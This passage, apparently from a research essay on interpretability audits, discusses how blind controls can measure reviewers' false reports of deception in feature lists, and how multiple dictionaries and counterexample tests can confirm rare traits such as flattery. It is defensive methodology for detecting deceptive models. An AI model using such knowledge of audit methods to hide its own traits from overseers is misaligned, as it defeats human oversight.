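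Blind controls would measure how often reviewers report traits that aren't there. Reviewers would receive feature lists from the model under audit and several ordinary models, without knowing which was which. If they would report deception for 90% of deceptive models but also for 60% of ordinary ones, a report of deception multiplies the odds that the model is deceptive by only 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6). If the rate for ordinary models is 10%, it multiplies the odds by nine. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparisons with randomised networks, but calls this a low bar. A normally trained model is a better control for character because it also represents villains and lies. However, it is hard to be sure that the control lacks the trait, and no control can recover a feature that reviewers have discarded.

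Training several dictionaries would catch some features that a single run misses, as it did with the ideology features in Qwen and Llama. Searchers could also remove false finds by keeping only features that appear in most of the dictionaries. But rare features are the least likely to recur, so this would tend to discard the unusual traits that the search is supposed to find. It seems better to keep features that appear only once and test them harder, for instance with the counterexamples that Ma and colleagues used. A searcher who suspects a flattery feature can write honest praise that should leave it inactive and subtle flattery that should activate it. This takes minutes and doesn't depend on whether another dictionary has the same feature.
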